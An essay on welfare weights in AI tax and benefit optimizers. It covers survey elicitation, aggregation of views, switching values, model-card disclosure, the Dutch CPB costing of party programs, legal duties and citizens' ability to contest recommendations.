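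An optimizer can't use these answers directly, because they show who is more deserving but not by how much. Saez and Stantcheva therefore showed each respondent five random pairs from 35 invented families and estimated how people trade off disposable income against tax. They found that paying an extra $1,000 in tax makes a family about as deserving as having $370 to $650 less to spend. If taxes didn't affect how much people earned, this would imply a best tax rate between 61% and 74%. The result depends on which families the calculation includes, and it's lower without the richest ones.

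The survey is good evidence that many people don't think like utilitarians. But weights that depend on tax paid can produce circular rankings. Sher points out that if a respondent has consistent views, such weights must get at least one of that person's comparisons wrong.

Another approach is to ask people to choose between societies from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing what position they would have in them. Suppose half the people in one society have $20,000 and half have $80,000, while everyone in another has the same income. Someone who finds the two equally attractive when the equal income is $40,000 has a λ of 1. At $37,200, λ is 1.3, and at $36,400 it is 1.4. Answers would therefore have to be accurate to within a few hundred dollars to distinguish the British exponent from the American one. The method also measures how people feel about risks to themselves, which matches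 their view of fairness only if they accept that a just society is the one a self-interested person would choose from behind the veil.

People may choose by a minimum income rather than a smooth formula. In Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer's laboratory experiments, described in their 1992 book *Choosing Justice*, most groups wanted to maximise average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, and very few chose maximin. Such a rule gives absolute priority to anyone below the minimum and equal weight to everyone above it, so the level of the minimum matters more than any exponent.

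### Combining people's answers

Even with perfect answers, a designer has to combine many views into one objective. Suppose five people say how many times as much a dollar should count for someone on $20,000 as for someone on $80,000, and their answers are 1, 2, 2, 4 and 100.

| Method | Combined ratio |
| --- | --- |
| Take the middle answer | 2 |
| Average the value of the richer person's dollar relative to the poorer person's, then invert | 2.2 |
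| Scale each respondent's two weights to average one, then average them | 2.6 |
| Multiply the answers and take the fifth root | 4.4 |
| Average the answers | 21.8 |

All five methods treat the respondents alike in some sense, but they give the fifth person very different amounts of influence. Under the method in the last row, that person determines nearly the whole result, and anyone who expected the designer to use it would have a reason to exaggerate. The middle answer is hard to manipulate, but it wouldn't change if the fifth person's answer fell from 100 to 3. By choosing a method, the designer also chooses how much each respondent's view counts, which adds a second set of weights to the first.

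An average can also hide a disagreement. In Saez and Stantcheva's survey, the answers of self-described liberals imply a tax rate of 85%, and those of conservatives imply 57%. A designer who gave the groups equal influence could average the rates and get 71%, which matches neither group's views. A sample with twice as many liberals would give 76%. Training a system on votes, as Democratic AI does, doesn't avoid the choice of whose views count, because that then depends on the voting rule.

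If a program rescales each respondent's weights every time incomes change and then averages them, the combined weights can favor policy A over B, B over C, and C over A, even though each respondent's own ranking is consistent. The designer can prevent this by adding up the respondents' welfare functions once, on a fixed scale, before the search begins.

### Optimizing over a range of weights

If several sets of weights are defensible, the designer doesn't have to pick one. The program can run with each of them:

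1. Choose a range, such as exponents from 0 (equal weights) to 1.5, and add any objectives of a different kind that people seriously propose.
2. Train the planner separately on each objective, from several random starting points.
3. Score every resulting policy on every objective, not only on the one that produced it.
4. Drop any policy that another policy beats on all of them by more than the random variation between runs.

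Suppose four policies remain after the training. The table shows what each person would gain or lose under each policy in a population where a third of people earn half the median income, a third earn the median and a third earn double the median. The last column shows the exponents for which each policy is best.

| Policy | Half the median | Median | Double | Best for exponents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
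| P | −$40 | +$20 | +$90 | below 0.27 |
| Q | +$60 | +$40 | −$80 | 0.27 to 0.94 |
| R | +$100 | $0 | −$150 | above 0.94 |
| S | +$30 | +$30 | −$70 | never |

Policy S can be ruled out because Q beats it at every exponent in the range. R is best at exponents of 1.0, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5, so people who disagree about which of these estimates is right can still agree on R. Someone who prefers equal weights would choose P instead, because it is best at an exponent of 0.

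The boundary at 0.94 is a switching value, the UK government's term for the point at which a change in an assumption changes the recommendation. Its guidance requires analysts to calculate these values for their preferred option. It also suggests testing how uncertainty about a group's income affects its weight, and a designer can test the exponent in the same way.

It seems better to give the decision makers P, Q and R with their switching values than to have the program pick the safest compromise. For exponents from 0 to 1.5, that compromise is Q, which is never more than about $50 behind the best policy, while R falls $120 behind at an exponent of 0. These gaps are totals for one person from each group, measured in dollars for the person on the median. But if the range ran only from 1 to 1.5, R would be best throughout. Whoever sets the ends of the range can therefore decide the outcome,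 and a range wide enough to include everybody's views may rule out very little.

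## Publishing the weights and letting people contest them

Whoever chooses the weights, or the range of weights, can decide which policy ranks highest, so the people affected need a way to see that choice and challenge it. How urgent this is depends partly on whether governments already use policy optimizers.

### What governments use AI for

No government is publicly known to have set its tax rates, benefit rules or budget with a policy optimizer. The AI Economist, LLM Economist and similar planners have run only in simulations. Governments mostly use AI for administration and forecasting.

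The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, examined 200 government uses of AI in *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI* and found most of them in public services and internal operations, with fewer in policymaking. A companion chapter, *AI in public financial management*, reports that finance ministries prefer automation and prediction to "prescriptive" AI, which recommends a course of action. For example, France's tax agency predicts which municipalities will run into financial trouble, and Brazil's treasury classifies local spending in 8 hours instead of 1,000. Australia's Department of Veterans' Affairs simulates the cost of policy decisions but doesn't search for the best one. According to NIPFP, an Indian research institute, tax authorities mainly use AI to detect fraud and enforce compliance.

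Russia's finance ministry is bringing AI somewhat closer to decisions about money. Ведомости's *Минфин планирует использовать ИИ для прогноза доходов госбюджета* (2026) reports that the ministry plans to forecast federal revenue with AI models. Infox.ru's *Минфин готовит ИИ к полноценной работе в бюджетном процессе* (2026) describes two further pilots. One checks ministries' spending requests. The other screens requests for extra money by looking for duplicates and comparing the requests with existing programs. This screening could influence who gets funding, but it doesn't design a budget.

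The UK Treasury has tested PolicyEngine UK, an open-source program that calculates how changes to taxes or benefits would affect households. *HMT: Policy Engine UK*, the Treasury's December 2024 entry in the government's public register of algorithms, lists the program as a pilot that the department was not using at the time. PolicyEngine predicts the effects of proposed policies, so it doesn't need an objective or welfare weights. The "household weights" in the entry are the number of real households each survey response represents. But someone could turn a simulator like this into a policy optimizer by adding an objective and a search method.

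The OECD warns that its 200 cases may not be representative, and officials told it that older systems can go unreported because people no longer think of them as AI. Governments have also used ranking formulas like PROGRESA's for decades to decide who gets help. Disclosure is therefore needed whether or not governments adopt AI tax planners.

### What to disclose

Björkegren and colleagues condensed their audit of PROGRESA into one short table, which VoxDev reprints. It lists the value the program placed on each household characteristic and each outcome, and says whether the program was egalitarian and whether it was paternalistic. This is a good model because a reader can take it in quickly. For a policy optimizer, an outsider also needs the assumptions that produced the recommendation. Zheng and colleagues suggest model cards, which are short standard documents that describe a trained model.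 A card for a tax planner could look like this, with invented entries:

| Item | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Objective in words | A dollar counts for more the poorer the person is, in proportion to 1/income |
| Objective as a formula | Sum of ln(yearly income after tax and benefits), with no discounting |
| Weights by income | 2.05 at the 10th percentile, 0.77 at the median, 0.26 at the 90th |
| Weights by group | Disabled adults 1.4, single parents 1.5, pensioners 1.1 |
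| Elasticity of taxable income | 0.25 in the simulation; estimates from tax data range from 0.1 to 0.5 |
| People and costs left out | 900,000 people in care homes and student housing; childcare costs |
| Rejected policies | The five next-best policies, with gains and losses for each group |
| Switching weight | The weight at which a different policy becomes best |

The agency should publish two sets of weights, one derived from the objective and one recovered from the recommended policy. If the objective gives top earners a weight of 0.26 and the policy implies 0.6, outsiders can ask whether the planner stopped too early, hit a legal limit or used a different elasticity. The agency should also specify which income the formula uses and whether the program recalculates anything during the run, since the AI Economist's published formulas are unclear on both points.

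The list of people left out should include their number and their effective weight, which is zero. Describing them as "outside the scope of the model" would hide the zero weight from most readers.

### The weight at which the recommendation changes

The last item on the card is probably the most useful to a non-specialist. Suppose an optimizer compares two policies for a population divided into a poorer half and a richer half:

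| Policy | Poorer half gains | Richer half gains | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $60 million | $100 million | $160 million |
| B | $90 million | $40 million | $130 million |

Policy A wins if every dollar counts the same. Policy B gives the poorer half $30 million more and the richer half $60 million less. If a poorer person's dollar counts w times as much as a richer person's, B wins when

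90w + 40 > 60w + 100

which simplifies to w > 2. Scaled to average one, the weights at this point are 1.33 for the poorer half and 0.67 for the richer half.

People can use this result without agreeing on w. Someone who thinks a poorer person's dollar counts two and a half times as much should choose B, and so should someone who thinks it counts ten times as much. A reader who prefers to calculate w from a formula can compare the answer with the switching value. If everyone in the poorer half has $30,000 and everyone in the richer half has $75,000, the British exponent of 1.3 gives a w of 3.3, so B is the better choice, as it is for any exponent above 0.76.

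The estimated gains are uncertain, so the switching value is too. If B gives the poorer half $81 million instead of $90 million, a 10% error, w has to exceed 2.9. If it gives them $99 million, w only has to exceed 1.5. The agency should therefore publish a range, here about 1.5 to 2.9, and identify the estimate that affects the range most.

The switching value also depends on which policies are on the list. Suppose the optimizer rejected a policy C that gives the poorer half $80 million and the richer half $75 million. C is the best of the three when w is between 1.25 and 3.5, and B is best only when w is above 3.5. An agency that wanted B could leave C off the list and truthfully report that B is the best listed policy whenever w exceeds 2. Outsiders can catch this only if they can see the rejected policies or add their own.

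### How the Netherlands compares party programs

The Dutch have compared rival economic plans in public since 1986, in a process that Jacobs and colleagues call unique in the world. Before a national election, the government's economic forecasting bureau, CPB, calculates what the parties' plans would do:

1. Each party decides whether to take part and sends the bureau a list of concrete measures. The bureau analyses this list instead of the published manifesto.
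2. The bureau makes a rough check of whether each measure is legal and practical.
3. It calculates the effects against the same baseline for every party.
4. It publishes the results side by side before the vote.

In 2021 the bureau worked through 1,457 measures from ten parties in three months, according to its own evaluation, *Evaluatie Keuzes in Kaart 2022-2025* (Overvest, Meijerink and Messelink, 2022). The latest edition, CPB's *Keuzes in Kaart 2027-2030* (2025), has 308 pages and covers topics including public finances, jobs, purchasing power and poverty. CPB says readers shouldn't treat the results as forecasts, because it largely ignores problems in carrying out the plans. It considers the exercise mainly useful for comparing parties.

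The bureau reports effects and leaves readers to decide how much each group's gains and losses matter. But the parties' submissions are detailed enough that Jacobs and colleagues could estimate the welfare weights they imply, using the bureau's elasticities. One of the researchers worked at the bureau, so this doesn't show that an outsider could have done the same.

Some people are hard to find in the results because the bureau leaves out measures that affect them. The 2023 edition included only measures worth more than €200 million, up from €100 million in 2021 (CPB, 2023). A benefit that paid €1,500 a year to 100,000 people would cost €150 million and be left out. CPB's later analysis of a coalition agreement, *Analyse budgettaire en economische effecten van het hoofdlijnenakkoord 2025-2028*, left out the effect on poverty of a fund for groups in financial difficulty, because the assumptions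 would have been too speculative. This is methodologically reasonable, but the poverty figures then omit money meant for people at risk of poverty. A list of omissions next to the main figures would make this clear.

### Whether the costing changed decisions

Overvest and colleagues interviewed seven parties, five ministries, four journalists and three independent experts. The interviewees said the costing forces parties to be specific and negotiators find the list of measures useful in coalition talks. The parties' submissions also included more than a third of about 550 policy options that official studies had analysed in advance. However, all seven parties had chosen to take part in the costing. The bureau also asked three parties that had declined to take part for interviews, but none gave one.

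Jacobs and colleagues cite a finding that 92% of the measures in the coalition agreement for 2012–2017 had already appeared in election programs. This suggests the plans matter after the election, but it doesn't show that the costing changed them, because parties would presumably pursue their own plans anyway.

Disclosure can inform voters even when it doesn't change a policy. In 2025, the bureau calculated that the plans of the VVD, a conservative-liberal party, would raise the share of people in poverty from 2.8% to 3.5% by 2030. One of the party's members of parliament admitted this and defended it, saying "We are making different choices" (DutchNews.nl, 2025). Voters learned about a trade-off that the party might not have advertised, and the party stood by it. This is a reasonable outcome in a democracy, even if it disappoints people who expect disclosure to protect the poor.

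Timing limited the bureau's influence on the next coalition agreement. Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de informateur* (2026), a letter dated 3 February to the lower house of parliament from the official who led the coalition talks, states that nobody had fully calculated the deal's effect on purchasing power. The bureau's analysis, CPB and PBL's *Analyse coalitieakkoord 2026-2030* (2026), was due on 20 February. It found that people on lower incomes would lose slightly more than those on higher incomes and that poverty would rise slightly. The negotiators had already agreed the deal by then, though parliament could still ask for changes.

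Participation has also varied. Parties with 99% of the seats in the lower house took part in the editions for 2011–2015 and 2013–2017, compared with 82% in 2021. Only eight parties took part in 2023. Some of those that refused called the bureau's models "neo liberal", according to DutchNews.nl's *CPB analyses eight election manifestos, public finances stable* (2023). Ten took part in 2025, but Geert Wilders's party, which was leading in the polls, stayed out. Under a voluntary system, a party or agency can keep its priorities vague by declining to take part, so disclosure should be compulsory for policy optimizers.

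### Simulators, registers and citizens' panels

Open-source tax simulators let outsiders test a policy. *UKMOD*, a simulator of British taxes and benefits, covers people whether or not they have earnings or other market income. *Policy impact assessment* (2026) used it to work out who would gain and lose from the British budget of autumn 2025. The analysis came out in February 2026, after Parliament had passed the budget, so it could inform later debate but not that vote. The Nuffield Foundation's *Advancing evidence-based policy with AI & tax-benefit microsimulation* describes a PolicyEngine project that will offer public reform calculators. Before a vote, a charity could use tools like these to work out the gains and losses from its own version of policy C and apply whatever weights it thinks are fair.

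People can learn from an algorithm register that a system exists. The Treasury's entry for PolicyEngine is fairly informative about data and accuracy. Almost 60% of PolicyEngine's calculations of national insurance, a tax on earnings, matched the department's existing model to within 0.5%, while its income tax results were less promising. But the entry has only "N/A" under "Appeals and review", and it has no heading for an objective or for welfare weights. An agency could therefore fill in the same form for a policy optimizer without mentioning either its objective or its weights.

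The Treasury also promised to assess how PolicyEngine would affect different demographic groups if it decided to use the program. Such an assessment is most useful before an agency commits to a policy. There is little evidence so far that registers or impact assessments have changed how governments design taxes or benefits.

Citizens' panels bring together randomly chosen members of the public to study an issue and make recommendations. Their influence on policy has varied. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly recommended legalising abortion in 2017, and voters approved the change in a referendum the next year. France's climate convention made 149 proposals in 2020, and the government weakened or dropped many of them, although the president had promised to pass them on unfiltered. These two cases suggest, but can't establish, that a panel has more influence when a binding vote follows.

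A panel could also help with welfare weights. Its members could hear evidence about the people the averages describe and then answer a narrower question, such as whether a dollar for the poorer half should count more than twice as much as a dollar for the richer half. They wouldn't have to choose an exponent or fill in a table of weights. The survey methods in the previous section can reach more people but give them less time to think.

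### Which legal duties apply

Most rules on government algorithms protect people from errors in their own cases. A program that recommends a benefit rate for a whole country doesn't decide any individual case, so these rules may not cover it.

| Rules | Program that decides a person's benefit claim | Program that recommends a national benefit rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Duties for high-risk systems, including explanations | Apparently none of the high-risk duties |
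| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Impact assessment, notice, explanation and a way to appeal | Probably none |
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Public record | Public record, if the program significantly influences the decision |

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or reclaim those benefits. A ranking algorithm for cash transfers would probably qualify if it meets the Act's definition of AI, but a points formula that officials wrote by hand might not meet that definition. The Act's right to an explanation covers decisions about a particular person that rely on a high-risk system, so it doesn't extend to someone who loses money because parliament adopted an optimizer's tax schedule.

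Canada's directive covers administrative decisions, meaning decisions officials make under legal powers that affect someone's rights, privileges or interests. It doesn't cover a tax schedule that parliament enacts. Whether it covers a benefit rate that a minister sets by regulation is less clear, but its duties to give notice, explain and offer an appeal make most sense for individual cases.

The UK standard is broader because it applies to central government tools that significantly influence decisions with a direct or indirect effect on the public. The Treasury's entry for PolicyEngine shows that a department can register a tool for policy analysis. But the standard only requires the department to publish information, and gives nobody a right to challenge the policy. Whether or not they use software, British authorities have a separate duty to consider how their policies affect people of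 different sexes, races and other protected groups. Income isn't a protected characteristic, so the duty doesn't require them to state how much weight they give to an extra pound for a poorer person.

The simplest way to fill these gaps would be to require the disclosure card whenever a public body relies on the results of a program that searches for policies. The requirement would apply to any such program that uses an objective to choose between policies, whether or not it counts as AI.

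### What people need to contest a policy

To contest an optimizer's recommendation, people need standing, reasons, a way to rerun the model and a body that can order a change.

Courts usually grant standing, the right to bring a challenge, to people whom a decision affects directly. This suits benefit claims better than tax schedules. For a policy that affects millions, it would be more practical to let members of parliament, local governments and organisations of affected people demand a formal answer.

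The agency must give reasons that a challenger can test, which may be hard for a learned policy. Zheng and colleagues see a possible trade-off between simplicity and welfare, because the AI Economist's irregular schedule scored higher than simpler ones but might be harder to explain. If the agency can't explain an odd drop in the tax rate, it could at least remove the drop, retrain the simulated workers, and publish the result. If welfare hardly changes, the simpler schedule seems better, because people can understand and challenge it.

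Challengers need to be able to rerun the model because a challenge may depend on facts the agency missed. Suppose a disability organisation finds that policy B would cut a benefit for people the simulation left out, costing the poorer half $20 million. B's gain for that half falls from $90 million to $70 million, and B beats A only if w is above 6, instead of 2. Someone who thinks a poorer person's dollar counts three times as much as a richer person's should therefore switch from B to A. The organisation could show this only if it had the results for each group and a way to add the missing people.

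Tax records are confidential, and the Treasury notes that not all of the data PolicyEngine uses are public. The agency can still test challengers' assumptions by running them on its own computers and publishing the totals. Challengers could be allowed to change the weights, elasticities, population and list of policies. Computing time needn't always be a serious obstacle, since a simple simulation like EconoJax trains within minutes, though a realistic national model would take longer.

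Dutch members of parliament already have part of this process. After the 2026 coalition agreement, they asked what would happen if moderate wage growth replaced some of the cuts to social security (Tweede Kamer, 2026). But in written answers published by the Tweede Kamer, the bureau said it had not estimated the cost of a full capital gains tax. Being able to ask questions therefore gives members less power than being able to have the model run again.

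Australia's Robodebt scheme shows why complaints need to reach a body with the power to act on them. The scheme was automated but didn't use AI, and because it decided individual cases, people could challenge it in court. From 2016, it compared the income welfare recipients had reported every two weeks with an average of their yearly income, and sent debt notices when the two didn't match. This produced false debts for people whose earnings varied, and they had to find old pay records to prove the debts were wrong. The OECD puts the number of incorrect notices at 470,000. People complained for years, but the method ended only after a court declared it unlawful in 2019. A public inquiry followed, and the government accepted 56 of its 57 recommendations, at least in principle.

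A court could not easily do the same for a tax schedule, since the law rarely says how much a poorer person's dollar should count. Parliament would have to hold the power to order a change. One workable rule would bar parliament from voting on an optimizer's recommendation until the agency has published its card and answered the formal challenges, including any reruns that a parliamentary committee orders. For rules that a minister can issue alone, the committee could have the power to send the proposal back.

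### Compromise, false precision and gaming

Explicit weights could make compromises harder. Parties often agree on a policy for different reasons, and a coalition might break up if it had to state how much a rich person's dollar counts. The switching value reduces this problem. Three parties that put w at 2.2, 3 and 10 can all support B over A without publishing their numbers. But if policy C is also on the list, the first two parties should prefer it to B. The disclosure would then upset their agreement, though it would also show that two of the three parties had a better option. Dutch parties have kept forming coalitions during decades of public costing, so publishing the effects of their plans doesn't make compromise impossible. It seems reasonable to let negotiators talk in private and require the card before parliament votes.

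False precision is a more serious problem. A weight of 1.33 looks like a measurement, even when it depends on a guess about behaviour. Jacobs and colleagues quote a study which found that people treat the Dutch bureau's results as "objective truth". Jaspers (2025) criticises politicians for this in *Politieke partijen zwelgen in de schijnwerkelijkheid van het Centraal Planbureau*. One of his examples is a party leader who attacked the VVD on television for pushing 150,000 people into poverty by 2030 and promised that his own party would lift 170,000 out of it by then. Figures that far ahead depend heavily on the model.

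Publishing the weights can give them an authority they don't deserve, although hiding them wouldn't make them more accurate. Ranges help, and so does a switching value, which lets people see what they would have to believe to prefer each policy. The bureau has also tried showing long-term effects as arrows instead of numbers. Most people Overvest and colleagues interviewed saw this as an improvement, but they still found the report as a whole too hard for the general public.

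A shared model can itself cause errors. Wynia's Week's *De zwakke rekenmeesters van het CPB helpen GroenLinks-PvdA* objects that the bureau gives every party the same underlying growth trend, whatever its plans. If a party's policies would change that trend, the comparison is unfair to it. But Overvest and colleagues point out that common assumptions stop a party from looking better just because it is more optimistic. A good compromise would be to use the common assumptions for the main results and let each party publish a rerun with its own.

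People can also game a published method. Some parties adjust their measures to get better results from the Dutch model. Others submit measures they don't support, or hold back ones they do. The bureau replies that tailoring a plan to a good model improves the plan, and that gaming does harm only when it exploits something unrealistic in the model, so it checks whether measures and results are realistic and fixes weak spots. This is fair for policies, but it doesn't cover an agency that chooses its elasticity, range of weights or list of alternatives to get the answer it wants. Giving challengers the right to change those inputs is a better safeguard, and it works only if the method is public.

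### Who controls the objective

In *The Means of Prediction* (2025), the economist Maximilian Kasy argues that the important political question about AI is who chooses the objective a system maximises. At present, that choice belongs to those who control the data, computing power, expertise and energy that AI needs. Kasy wants the people affected by these systems to share that control democratically. On this view, publishing the weights without changing anything else lets people see whose interests an agency ranks lower, but gives them no control over the ranking.

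The evidence in this section mostly supports him. The VVD kept its plans after the poverty figures came out, and the Treasury's register has no appeal process. A court ruling struck down Robodebt's method. A published card wouldn't stop a government with a secure majority from openly using an AI planner to raise inequality.

But a parliament that can reject a tax schedule can't use that power to correct the weights unless its members know what they are. Disclosure can also help people who have no official role. VoxDev points out that a local organisation can audit a proposed vaccine allocation without the government's permission and take the results to a public hearing. The audit requires estimates of who benefits from the vaccine, which the organisation may not be able to produce itself, so publishing the data also shifts a little power to the organisation.

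Kasy's objection is hardest to answer for private companies. If a delivery platform disclosed that its pricing software gives them a weight of zero, customers and drivers could complain or leave, but they couldn't vote on the objective. They would need a regulator with the power to change the objective, or seats on the body that sets it.
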